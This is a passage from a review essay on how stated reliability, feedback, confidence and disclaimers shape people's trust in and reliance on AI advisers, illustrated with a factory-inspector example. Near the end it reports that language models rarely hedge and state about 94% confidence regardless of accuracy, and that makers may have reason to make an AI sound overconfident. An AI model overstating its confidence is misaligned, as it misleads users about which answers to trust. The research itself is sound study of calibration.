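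This correction calls for caution because it magnifies the uncertainty along with the estimate, widening the interval from 0.14–0.35 to 0.27–0.67. It also applies to every other predictor. Participants in the Schrills experiment estimated the AI's reliability only once, and that estimate correlated at 0.37 with their agreement. If a single estimate is noisier than a long questionnaire, correcting for noise would raise the correlation for believed reliability more than it would raise the one for trust.

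A second reason for low correlations is *restricted range*. When everybody uses the same system, under the same conditions and with the same description of it, people's trust will vary less than it does across all the systems they meet in life. Let *r* be the correlation across that wider range, and let *u* be the standard deviation of trust among the people studied divided by its standard deviation across the wider range. If the relationship is otherwise the same, then:

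correlation in the study = u × r ÷ √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

For example, if *r* is 0.50 and trust varies only 60% as much in the study, the correlation falls to about 0.33. The noise in the earlier example would then reduce it to about 0.22. So a fairly strong relationship could produce correlations like those among the students and the dermatologists.

However, the formula assumes that trust and dependence are related in the same way across systems as among users of one system. The sorting experiment gives a reason to doubt this. Using two systems increased the variation in trust, and with it the correlation, but the systems also differed in actual reliability. People may have relied more on the better system simply because they had seen it perform better. A higher correlation across many systems would then be partly due to differences in reliability, not only to trust.

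### When people rate their trust

The timing of a trust rating can distort its correlation with dependence in either direction. A rating from before the task can be out of date by the time people make most of their decisions, and it will then predict their behaviour less well than their current trust would. In the sorting experiment, trust in the poorer system dropped significantly between the end of practice and the end of the main task.

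Late ratings have the opposite problem, because using an AI can change how people feel about it. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) tested this in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* by randomly assigning 300 people to plan events, such as a dinner party, with or without advice from a generative AI. Those who saw the advice ended up more confident in both the AI and themselves. In most of the studies in the table, participants rated their trust only at the end, so part of the correlation may exist because dependence affected trust. The sorting experiment did measure trust before the end, but after accounting for the difference between its two systems, it offers little evidence that earlier trust predicts later reliance.

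### Nothing to lose

Lee and See's definition of trust requires that people be vulnerable, but most participants in these experiments weren't. Spillner and colleagues paid everyone £3 to decide about imaginary duties towards students, and Warren and colleagues paid everyone £4.50 to check claims. The dermatologists weren't paid, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Someone who has little trust in the AI can still follow it in such a study, because checking takes effort and a mistake has no consequences for them.

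In an experiment at Humboldt University in Berlin, 65 people repaired a transmitter mast in virtual reality, both half a metre and 70 metres above the ground. They had to coat a ramp with the right protective material before walking on it. If they chose wrongly and didn't retreat in time, the ramp broke and they experienced a virtual fall. About half of them had an aid that recommended a coating, and the experimenters asked them to check its diagnosis against instrument readings. Those with the aid checked more readings at 70 metres than at half a metre, but their trust ratings did not differ detectably.

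Risk can therefore change how much people depend on an aid without changing how much they say they trust it, so accurate trust ratings from a low-stakes experiment could still predict behaviour poorly when more is at stake. This does not show that trust and dependence become more closely related as risk increases. To find out whether they do, researchers have to test, at different levels of risk, whether changes in the machine affect behaviour by changing trust.

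### What a mediation test adds

Comparing shares of explained variation cannot show whether stated reliability or felt trust matters more, because each share depends on how much that factor varies in the study. In the speed-dating experiment by Yin and colleagues, stated reliability accounted for 6.1% of the variation in switching before feedback. If the effect is linear, halving the gaps between the reliability figures shown to participants would cut that share to about 1.5%, even though each percentage point of stated reliability would affect behaviour as much as before. The 5.8% for trust among the dermatologists likewise depends on how much their trust varied.

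A *mediation test* asks how much of the statement's effect passes through trust. Suppose the factory randomly shows 80% to half its inspectors and 95% to the others. Those who read 95% switch to the AI's answer in 6 more of every 100 disagreements. They also rate their trust 0.4 points higher. Among inspectors who read the same figure, each extra point of trust goes with 5 more switches per 100 disagreements. The calculation is then:

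indirect effect = effect of the statement on trust × relation of trust to dependence = 0.4 × 5 = 2

direct effect = total effect − indirect effect = 6 − 2 = 4

Changes in trust would explain two of the six extra switches, and the other four would be a direct effect, not explained by trust. If felt trust alone determined dependence, the direct effect would be zero.

The weak point is the figure of 5 switches per point of trust, which is still a correlation because the factory randomly assigned the statements but not trust. If the belief picture is right, the test will attribute some switches to trust even though trust has no effect of its own. Measuring believed reliability as well would help, if people can tell the two questions apart. Noise in the trust ratings tends to cause the opposite error, making the indirect effect look too small.

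Chancey and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, ran a test of this kind at two levels of risk. They varied how reliable an automated system was and which kind of error it tended to make. They also warned some participants that performing poorly would mean staying longer for no extra pay. Trust mediated the system's effect on compliance only among the warned participants. Bustamante (2009) and Wiczorek and Manzey (2010) didn't vary the risk and found no mediation through trust.

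This result is the best available support for the idea that trust affects behaviour mainly when people have something to lose. If so, the Schrills experiment was a poor place to look for the effect, because many participants may have had no realistic chance of a bonus. But participants here risked only a longer session, and the mediation effect could be significant in one group and not the other by chance. Chancey and colleagues also varied the machine's behaviour rather than what people read about it, so their result does not show that stated reliability works through trust, even when the stakes are high.

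Küper and colleagues ran a mediation analysis with no random assignment. Dermatologists who generally trusted technology also trusted this AI more, and those who trusted it more gave its advice more weight. Through this indirect path, each additional point of general trust in technology was associated with a 0.024 increase in the weight of advice. The data are consistent with general trust leading to trust in a particular system, and that trust leading to dependence. But the dermatologists rated their trust after using the AI, so depending on its advice may instead have led them to trust it.

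### When trust and dependence move separately

Cases in which trust or dependence changes without the other can be more informative than a correlation between them. After every decision in the main task, Wiczorek and Meyer told half their participants whether they had been right. This feedback increased both compliance and reliance, and it accounted for about 18% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. It had no significant effect on trust. Wiczorek and Meyer claim in their abstract that feedback increased trust as well, but their results do not support that. Among users of the better system, reliance was twice as high with feedback as without it, while the average trust rating was 3.4 out of 5 with feedback and 3.3 without it.

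This is hard to explain on the trust picture. With only 20 people in each group, the single question may have been too crude to detect a change in trust, although it clearly detected the difference between the two systems. The result fits the belief picture better, since people who learn after each decision that they should have followed the system can conclude that following it leads to better decisions. Wiczorek and Meyer did not ask participants how accurate they thought the system was, so this explanation is still a guess.

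Spillner and colleagues also found that differences in trust did not always match differences in reliance. Participants who had to give their own answer first accepted more of the AI's wrong predictions, but did not report more trust overall. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject reported more trust, but did not follow the AI more. Explanations were associated with more trust among participants who answered first and slightly less among those who saw the AI's answer immediately, but had no detectable effect on agreement with the AI in either group. Spillner and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance are related but distinct and that researchers should measure both.

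### Weighing trust against self-confidence

How much someone trusts an adviser may matter less than whether she trusts it more than herself. Researchers on automation have long proposed that people use a machine when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and do the task by hand when their self-confidence is higher. By this rule, an inspector who rates her trust in the AI at 5 out of 7 would follow it if she rated her self-confidence at 4 but overrule it if she rated her self-confidence at 6. This could be another reason why trust alone predicts dependence so poorly.

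Wiczorek and Meyer designed their sorting experiment to test this hypothesis. Working alone, the students were right about 82% of the time, which was more often than one system and less often than the other. The hypothesis predicts that more self-confident people will rely on a system less, but the students' confidence in their unaided decisions did not correlate with compliance, reliance or performance.

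Average ratings did not predict dependence either. Students rated their confidence in themselves at 3.5 out of 5 and their trust in the poorer system at 2.5, so they should have ignored it. They followed it to some extent anyway, and their accuracy fell to about 79%. Those with the better system and no feedback reached only about 84%, although they would have scored 90% by following every recommendation. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat an aid as a member of the team, and so feel they should take some of its advice even when the aid is poor and contribute something themselves even when it is better than they are.

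In another experiment, Colombatto and colleagues got a different result when they measured confidence in particular tasks. They asked 200 people in the United States to plan four events. Before each one, participants rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were in their own planning and in a generative AI's help. They could then click a button to request the AI's advice, and the most complete plan for each event would win $10. Participants requested advice for 81% of the events. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence in the AI multiplied the odds of a request by about 5, and the same increase in self-confidence divided them by about 5. The two effects did not interact, which is consistent with people simply weighing their confidence in the AI against their confidence in themselves.

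Once people had the advice, confidence mattered much less. Colombatto and colleagues measured how closely each plan resembled the AI's text on a scale from 0 to 1. An increase of one standard deviation in self-confidence lowered the similarity by 0.03, and the same increase in confidence in the AI raised it by 0.02. More than half of the plans written with advice scored above 0.8. Asking for advice and using it are apparently different decisions, so confidence would look far more important in a study that counts only requests than in one that measures only how much of the advice people use.

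Self-confident participants were not measurably more careful either. The researchers had removed one important step from each piece of advice. Participants who asked for advice included that step in 15% of their plans, compared with 30% for those who declined it. Neither self-confidence nor confidence in the AI predicted who would include the step, but so few people included it that the test could easily have missed a modest relationship.

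The clearest evidence that self-confidence affects whether people accept an AI's answer comes from a very small sample. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 master's students worked on visual puzzles with eight possible answers each. They chose an answer, rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5, and then saw the AI's choice. The interface showed that the AI's past accuracy was about 76%, and students earned money for each correct answer. In 206 trials, the AI's choice differed from the student's first answer. Students switched to the AI's answer in 82% of these trials when their confidence was 1, but in only 36% when it was 5. Each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of switching by 0.58 (interval 0.45 to 0.75).

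This is a large effect, but Cohen and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance or assign confidence at random. Students may have been less confident on puzzles where the AI's answer was easier to recognise as correct.

The difference between general and case-by-case confidence may explain Wiczorek and Meyer's null result. They asked each student for one overall rating, but a student who was fairly confident in general would still have been sure about some products and unsure about others. Küper and colleagues also compared people, testing whether trust mattered less for dermatologists who were more confident in their first answers, and found no such pattern. An overall trust score has the same limitation, because it can't explain why the same inspector follows the AI on one part and overrules it on the next.

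Following one's confidence helps only if it is well founded. The students were right about only 37% of the puzzles before they saw the AI's answer, yet their average confidence was 3.7 out of 5. The AI was right in only 108 (52%) of what appear to be the same 206 disagreements, so the 76% doesn't mean that the students should almost never have overruled it. They ended up with the right answer in 103 of the disagreements, five fewer than if they had always followed the AI.

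## What happens when experience differs from what users were told?

The inspector who has read "80% reliable" will check thousands of parts, and may find that the AI's labels are right more often or less often than that. Psychologists distinguish between learning a probability from *description*, such as a number on a screen, and from *experience*, by seeing one outcome after another. The description gives her the long-run rate at once, but she has to believe it, and the manufacturer may have measured it on other parts. Experience comes from her own parts, but in small samples that may contain no failures. If an AI is right 95% of the time, about 60% of runs of ten labels contain no mistakes. Someone who has seen only such a run could conclude that the AI never fails, while a colleague who has read the figure expects it to fail on one part in 20.

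Seeing the labels is not enough, because the inspector also has to find out which of them were right. Without that feedback, she can only compare the labels with her own answers. If she is right in a share *s* of cases and the AI in a share *p*, and their errors are independent, the two will match in this share:

matches = s × p + (1 − s) × (1 − p)

If a user labels 60% of parts correctly, the AI's labels will match hers on 50% of parts when it guesses at random and on 60% when it is always right. In a batch of 50 parts, chance alone shifts the match rate by about 7 points either way, so without feedback she could easily fail to notice that the AI had gone from guessing at random to making no mistakes. With feedback, she would see its correct labels rise from about 25 to 50.

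Users' experience can do little to correct a stated accuracy figure unless they learn whether the AI's recommendations were right. If they do, the results they see can replace the figure, much as a poor score on the feedback screen did in the speed-dating experiments. The experiments in this section followed people across a series of cases, but only some showed them the outcomes.

### An aid that gets better or worse

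In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) changed an aid's actual reliability while people were using it. Participants saw images made of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49 and had to say which colour was more common. They gave an answer, saw the aid's recommendation, and could then change their answer. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over six blocks of 50 images for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Every ten images, participants rated how much they agreed that they could trust the system.

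Participants had read only that the system was not always accurate and that they should therefore examine each sample themselves. They received no figure for the system's reliability and no feedback on their answers.

Trust ratings did not differ between the groups and did not change detectably in either. But the switch rate rose by about 2 percentage points per block with the improving aid and fell by about 3 with the deteriorating one. These two trends differed statistically significantly from each other, though neither was significant alone. Holland and colleagues conclude that dependence can change separately from trust.

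If they are right, how much people depend on recommendations can differ from how much they trust them even when nobody has stated a reliability. Schrills and colleagues found a weak link between trust and dependence in their experiment, and interpreted it as a reason to consider stated reliability as the explanation instead. The colour experiment suggests that a weak link is not evidence for that explanation, because its participants were not given a reliability figure.

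The change in switching could also occur without participants learning anything about the aid. An aid that is always right disagrees only with wrong first answers, while one that is right half the time also disagrees with many correct ones. Suppose a participant is right on 70% of the images. When the aid disagrees with her, she switches 50% of the time if her first answer was wrong but only 30% if it was right, because she tends to be surer of her correct answers. She will switch in 36% of disagreements with the 50%-accurate aid and in 50% with the perfect one. This 14-point difference is about as large as the changes in the experiment.

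Holland and colleagues suspect that participants followed the aid whether or not their own first answers were right, which would rule out this explanation. But they don't report switching separately for right and wrong first answers. The explanation would also account for the flat trust ratings, because without feedback people may not have noticed that the aid was changing.

The sample is another weakness. Of 139 recruits, only 80 remained after the researchers excluded those who had scored below 56.7% on their first answers. People who find the task hard most need an aid, and they may use it differently.

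Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues had earlier used a similar colour task in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, but did not ask participants for a first answer. Trust fell when the aid's reliability dropped from 100% to 50%, but also when it rose from 50% to 100%. In a second experiment, trust increased when reliability rose from 70% to 100%. The researchers conclude that trust is hard to restore once people have used a poor system, and recommend that people start using automation only when it is reliable enough. Holland and colleagues describe the first answer as the main difference between the two studies, so participants in the earlier study presumably also had no stated reliability figure or feedback.

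In the group whose aid improved from 50%, people's performance improved while their trust declined. This shows that they still used the aid to some extent, but not that they came to use it more, since a better aid could raise their performance even if they used it no more than before. For example, someone who is right 70% of the time alone and takes the aid's side in a constant 40% of disagreements will score 62% with the 50% aid and 82% with the perfect one.

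### Half the Bayesian step

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) studied how 240 American adults learned from seeing whether an AI was right. Participants checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures, ten times each and in random order, with what appeared to be the same AI. The researchers had scripted it to be right on 30% of the grammar items, 60% of the trips and 90% of the pictures, and the procedure did not include telling participants these rates. Each time, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer for them, before seeing its answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time, which directly measured how reliable they believed it was.

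Biswas and colleagues compared the changes in these estimates with *Bayesian updating*, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence. For a belief about how often something succeeds, the rule amounts to:

new belief = old belief + (outcome − old belief) ÷ (prior weight + number of outcomes so far)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The *prior weight* is how firmly someone holds her initial belief, expressed as a number of imaginary earlier outcomes. Before each task, the researchers asked participants what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right and if it were wrong, then calculated the prior weight from their responses.

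Suppose the inspector initially believes that the AI is right 80% of the time. She says that one correct label would raise her estimate to 82% and one wrong label would lower it to 72%. These estimates differ by 10 percentage points, which implies a prior weight of (1 ÷ 0.10) − 1 = 9. Her belief is as firm as if she had already seen nine labels. If the first label is wrong, the full Bayesian step is (0 − 0.80) ÷ (9 + 1) = −0.08, which takes her to 72%, as she said.

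The participants' estimates responded to outcomes at 0.52 times the Bayesian rate. At that rate, the inspector's estimate would drop to about 76% after a wrong label and rise to 81% after a right one, a gap of about 5 points instead of 10. If only five of the first ten labels were right, her estimate would fall to 64% with full Bayesian updating, but only to 72% at the participants' rate. Under the earlier rule for overriding, she would then follow the AI on parts where she was 70% sure of a different answer, when she should have overruled it.

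Participants learned about half as fast as they forecast they would, not necessarily half as fast as the evidence required. People may exaggerate how much a single mistake would change their opinion. Errors in estimating the prior weight would also tend to pull the result below 1. The strictest analysis used 3,430 of the 7,200 trials because many forecasts were unusable (for example, some people said a correct answer would lower their opinion of the AI). Looser criteria gave similar rates of 0.47 to 0.49.

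### Beliefs that carry over

Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. A person whose final estimate in one task was 10 points higher than someone else's started the next task about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational benchmark, since skill at grammar is little evidence of skill at planning trips. That benchmark seems too strict, because the same system was apparently doing both tasks, and one that keeps making mistakes in the first may well have been built carelessly.

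Some of this correlation could also come from people who are generous or harsh in all their estimates. But the order of the tasks was random, and when the researchers left the earlier estimates out of the analysis, the AI's actual score in the previous task predicted what people expected in the next one. When they included those estimates, the score did not improve the prediction. So the AI's record does seem to have affected later expectations, by influencing people's earlier estimates. If the factory's AI has done badly on screws, the inspector may expect less of it on valves, whatever reliability the screen shows for valves.

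### Do people act on these beliefs?

People who believed the AI was more accurate let it answer more often. Among people with equal self-confidence, each additional 10 points of believed reliability multiplied the odds of delegating by about 1.2, which would raise a 25% delegation rate to about 29%.

In Biswas and colleagues' analysis that included both belief and self-confidence, 10 more points of self-confidence lowered the odds of delegating by nearly a sixth. This contradicts their introduction, which says that self-confidence did not matter once they took belief into account. They also call belief the dominant influence, but the two effects were too close in size to tell clearly which was larger. These results fit the idea that people compare the AI with themselves, as they seemed to in Colombatto and colleagues' experiment when deciding whether to ask for planning advice.

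In *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025), Cooper, Lim and colleagues give expectations a similar role but call the result trust. Participants tried to detect deepfakes, which are realistic fabrications made with AI. They received an AI's advice either with the material or after making a first evaluation. The advice improved detection, and its timing did not affect performance. In the researchers' computational model, people's trust changed with their expectations of the AI's ability, and that trust affected how willing they were to agree with it.

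A quantity that rises and falls with the AI's expected ability is very close to believed reliability, so the model supports the view that changing expectations guide behaviour. It doesn't show that a feeling of trust has a separate effect. The abstract doesn't mention a stated accuracy or feedback on answers. If participants had neither, their expectations must have come from their prior assumptions and from how well the advice fitted what they saw. Expected accuracy is probably not the only influence on dependence. *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence* (2025), a separate deepfake experiment with 400 people, found that participants also adjusted their dependence to the risk they perceived.

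### An adviser that is always wrong

A chatbot can argue for its answer, which gives people something to judge besides its record. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much the record matters in such conversations. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In all but one part of the study, the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched answers.

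The instructions warned that "The advisor may not always be correct" and asked participants to think critically. They gave no figure. Some participants saw the correct answer after every conversation, and others never did. The table shows how many switched to the model's answer in the fifth conversation:

| Experiment | Participant's first answer | Feedback | Model right 4 times | Model right twice | Model never right |
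|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Sure and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Sure and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Usually sure | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

The third experiment is the best test because it randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. With feedback, a good record made the model much more persuasive. Without feedback, the model that had been wrong all four times was at least as persuasive as the one that had always been right (48% versus 38%, not a significant difference). Participants had the same number of conversations either way, so the effect of the model's record depended on the feedback.

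Even with feedback, 61% of the unsure participants in the first experiment followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row. When there are two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because one can choose the opposite. But four errors don't make a fifth certain, and someone who starts with a high opinion of the adviser and learns slowly might reasonably, given her beliefs, keep following it. If the inspector starts with a belief of 80% and a prior weight of 9, full Bayesian updating would bring her to 55% after four errors, while updating at about half that rate would leave her at 67%. The participants' confidence in their first answers was equivalent to being about 60% sure, so they should have switched if they put the adviser's reliability at 67%, but not if they put it at 55%.

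The prior weight in this calculation is invented, and participants were also responding to arguments. In the third experiment, the model persuaded 42% of the people who talked with it, while a line stating the supposedly correct answer persuaded 17% of those who saw only that. After seeing the model get four questions right, two-thirds of people let it talk them out of a correct answer, even though they had been 95% confident in it on average.

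People without feedback resisted some false claims. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, which were mostly about questions they felt sure of, the always-right model persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it, and the always-wrong model persuaded 53%. But when they later reached a question they were unsure about, they did not hold the earlier false claims against the model.

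The fourth experiment compared the model with human advisers, and all participants received feedback. When the adviser was the model, 90% switched if its record was perfect and 55% if it was mixed, whereas the shares were 51% and 45% when the adviser was another participant. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may think past behaviour predicts a machine's future behaviour better than a person's. They also suggest that the human advisers may have undermined their own record by explaining their assigned answers badly, since they often didn't understand why those answers were right.

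### An answer instead of "I don't know"

All these tasks required an answer, but people at work can often decline to decide. The inspector might set a doubtful part aside for a second opinion. An AI could affect how often she does that, and neither the switch rate nor the agreement rate would measure that effect.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants got six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that a particular language model nearly always got wrong. Some participants could see that model's answers, and others had no AI. The published procedure doesn't mention telling participants how reliable the AI was or whether answers were right.

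People withheld between 17% and 44% of their answers without the AI, depending on the experiment and the payment, and between 1% and 8% with it. The share fell whether they had to request the advice or saw it automatically. Among people with no money at stake, 27.5% of answers were correct without the AI and 9.2% with it, so some people must have given up answers they would have got right. In the experiment that asked people how confident they were, confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 with the AI.

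Some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. Under this rule, people make money on average only by answering when they are more than 50% likely to be right. In the fourth of the five experiments, which repeated the rule with every question, people with the AI were right 16% of the time and withheld 8% of their answers, so they lost about 36 cents over the six questions. People without it lost about 3 cents. The payments made people with the AI more careful. They requested advice on 4.5 of the six questions on average instead of 5.3, and withheld somewhat more answers, but still far fewer than people without the AI.

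Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but participants could not have known that. They had no accuracy figure or track record to go on, only their existing assumptions about AI. If they believed its answers were right about three-quarters of the time, as their average confidence of 76 suggests, answering was the better choice even with money at stake. Their mistake was in that belief, and nothing in the experiment would have corrected it. The researchers leave open whether people trusted the AI, found it easier to commit to an answer once they had one, or were swayed by its fluent wording.

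### Is belief the common cause?

Much of the evidence from people who saw outcomes fits the view that believed reliability determines both trust and dependence. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants who saw the model fail more often reported more errors and followed it less. Participants also rated the always-wrong model as less reliable and less likeable than the others. In the Delft experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people's beliefs about reliability changed with the outcomes, and how much they delegated changed with those beliefs.

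When people saw no outcomes, their beliefs about a model's reliability did not always match how much they followed it. Participants in the second experiment by Jones and colleagues rated the always-right model as wrong less often than the always-wrong one (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), yet followed both equally on the last question. One reason may be that nearly everyone followed the model on that question, which left little room for a difference. The colour experiment is harder to interpret because Holland and colleagues did not ask participants how accurate they thought the aid was. If believed reliability changed and trust did not, the two are less closely connected than the belief picture implies. If neither changed, some of the switching probably came from people's doubts about particular images.

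Trust may also have an effect of its own. Biswas and colleagues found that people with a greater general tendency to trust automation delegated more, even when the analysis accounted for their beliefs about this AI. These people also started with higher estimates of its accuracy, by about 8 points for each point on a five-point trust scale. Trust therefore seems to increase delegation partly by raising people's estimates of the AI's accuracy. The rest of its influence could be a separate effect, or it could appear only because a single estimate on a slider measures belief imperfectly.

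The Delft data could help to settle this, because participants rated their trust in the system and its chance of being right after every trial. If trust matters in its own right, people who report more trust should delegate more on the next trial than others who gave the same estimate. The main analyses use the estimates but not the trust ratings. The data also can't show how people would weigh a stated reliability figure against the system's record, since participants never received such a figure. The experiment could be repeated with half the participants told 60% and the other half 90%, and with the same outcomes for everyone. This would show how long the stated figure continued to affect people's beliefs, trust and decisions.

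## How should an interface state reliability?

A stated reliability figure can change how often the inspector follows the AI. But because the figure is the same for every part, she can't use it to identify which labels are wrong, however long its effect lasts.

Suppose that half the parts are of an old design, which is easy for the AI, and half are of a new design, which is hard for it. The AI is right about 95% of the easy parts and 50% of the hard ones, so the screen truthfully says 72.5%. The inspector is right about 70% of each. In every 100 parts, she can expect this many correct verdicts:

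| What she does | 50 easy parts | 50 hard parts | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 35 | 35 | 70 |
| Always follows the AI | 47.5 | 25 | 72.5 |
| Follows it on easy parts only | 47.5 | 35 | 82.5 |

If their errors are independent, she and the AI will disagree at first on about 41 parts. If she switches to the AI's answer equally often on easy and hard parts, her score will be between 70, if she never switches, and 72.5, if she always does. A general statement about the AI's reliability can therefore add at most 2.5 correct verdicts in 100, while knowing which parts are hard for the AI adds another 10.

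She can't identify those parts by how difficult she finds them, because they are no harder for her. She might learn from the AI's mistakes, but people may not pay much attention to where they occur. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), participants predicted whether an AI tool would draw diagrams successfully, then bid to use it. The average bid was $0.27 among people who had seen one error and $0.21 among those who had seen five. It was almost the same for errors on easy tasks ($0.23) and hard ones ($0.25). These results only hint that people form one general opinion of the tool, because a single bid can't show whether they would have used it selectively.

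Increasing trust doesn't solve the problem either. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

### A score for each recommendation

An AI confidence score could supply the missing information. If the screen showed 95% beside easy parts and 50% beside hard ones, the inspector could get 82.5 parts right. But this works only if the scores are accurate.

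Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI answered ten of the puzzles correctly. The label was helpful on eight puzzles (high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one), misleading on seven and medium on five. The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points where the label was helpful (interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points where it was misleading (0 to 4).

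Participants often rejected correct advice when it came with low confidence. The researchers calculated an index for cases where the participant was wrong at first and the AI was right. It equals 1 when people reject such advice as often as they accept it, and is higher when they reject it more often. It was 0.53 for high-confidence advice and 5.96 for low-confidence advice.

Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when the labels were misleading, but people who simply followed the labels would produce the same pattern. This is because misleading labels showed high confidence when the AI was wrong and low confidence when it was right. The labels these people followed would have been nearly worthless overall, since they were helpful eight times and misleading seven times. Everyone saw the same labels on the same puzzles, so differences between the puzzles may also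 explain part of the effect.

Participants rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 versus 1.87 on a four-point scale), but they rated advice with helpful labels as only slightly more useful than advice with misleading ones (2.21 versus 2.09). A manufacturer that relied on user ratings would therefore have a good reason to make its AI sound more confident than it should.

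In the speed-dating experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin, higher confidence scores had no clear effect on how often people followed the model, perhaps because even the lowest scores did not imply that the other answer was more likely. In the puzzle experiment, the Italian phrase for "slightly confident" may have sounded more like a warning.

### Uncertainty in words

A language model can describe its uncertainty in its answer, but that description may have little to do with how likely the answer is to be right. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarises research showing that models rarely hedge. In one study, their stated confidence averaged 94% across tasks, regardless of the quality of their explanations. Such a model would be no more useful to the inspector than a fixed figure, because its confidence would look the same on easy and hard parts.

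*U-Lens* (2026) cites experiments in which expressions of uncertainty changed people's trust, their agreement with a model and their performance. It adds that after a long answer, users still have to decide, in limited time, which doubtful passages matter for their task and what to do about them. The wording helps most if it reflects the model's actual confidence. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on chatbot errors and describes a study in which matching a model's explanations to its internal confidence narrowed the gap between how confident users were and how accurate the model was.

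### Warnings without a number

A notice such as "This assistant can make mistakes" is a reliability statement without a number. It applies to every answer, so, like the 72.5% figure, it doesn't help people tell which answers are wrong.

Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In a study by Kıyak and colleagues, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not detectably change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) also found disclaimers ineffective. However, it collected ratings from only 52 people, most of them young and technically literate, and did not measure whether they had read the disclaimer.

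A reminder attached to each answer may do better. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people to answer two difficult logic questions from an American law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and answered again. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned each participant good or bad advice.

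One group saw the advice alone, and another saw it with a reminder to verify it. A third group saw the advice with coloured highlighting on the words for which the model's uncertainty was high. The fourth group saw reasons for an answer but not the answer itself, so participants had to work it out. The table shows how often people followed the advice on the logic questions when it differed from their first answer. The ratio is the rate for good advice divided by the rate for bad advice, so a ratio of 1 means people couldn't tell good advice from bad.

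| Group | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Only the reminder raised the ratio significantly (*p* = 0.04), and this may be due to chance. The researchers made 12 such comparisons across the two tasks without correcting for multiple testing, and the other 11 showed no significant improvement. The groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly in either task.

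The more elaborate designs had clearer drawbacks. With the jars, leaving the answer implicit nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice relative to their first answer. It also reduced the share who moved towards good advice at all from 91% to 67%. Highlighting reduced the share who fully adopted good advice from 47% to 30%, and people rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful. The highlighting may also have confused them, because it showed uncertainty in the model's choice of words, which is different from uncertainty about whether a claim is true.

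A sceptical instruction given once, before people start, looks less promising. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had 131 people classify 216 images in two sessions, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. The images were geometric shapes or pictures that might be AI-generated. The advice was about 90% accurate at the start and the end, but only 45% accurate in between. Before the second session, half the participants were told that the AI performed well and that they should use its advice. The other half were also told that its errors could be obvious to humans, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

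The sceptical instruction made no detectable difference to how often people accepted the advice or switched to it. The researchers also measured how well people distinguished the two kinds of image, using a statistic called *d′*, which is zero for someone who is guessing. Correct advice improved *d′* slightly but reliably less in the sceptical group (about 1.4) than in the neutral group (about 1.5). Incorrect advice lowered it by 0.64 in the sceptical group and 0.68 in the neutral group. That difference was not reliable, so the instruction did not clearly protect people from bad advice. The abstract says that the instruction worsened performance, but the intervals for the overall improvements overlapped (0.85 in the sceptical group and 0.89 in the neutral group), and the result in one of the four versions of the experiment favoured the sceptical group.

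Peters and Scharlau suggest that a disclaimer shown throughout the task, like the one Bo and colleagues used, may work better than one shown only beforehand. Nobody has yet compared the two with the same wording and task. A user who sees the same reminder on a thousand parts may also stop reading it.

### Explaining the limits at the start

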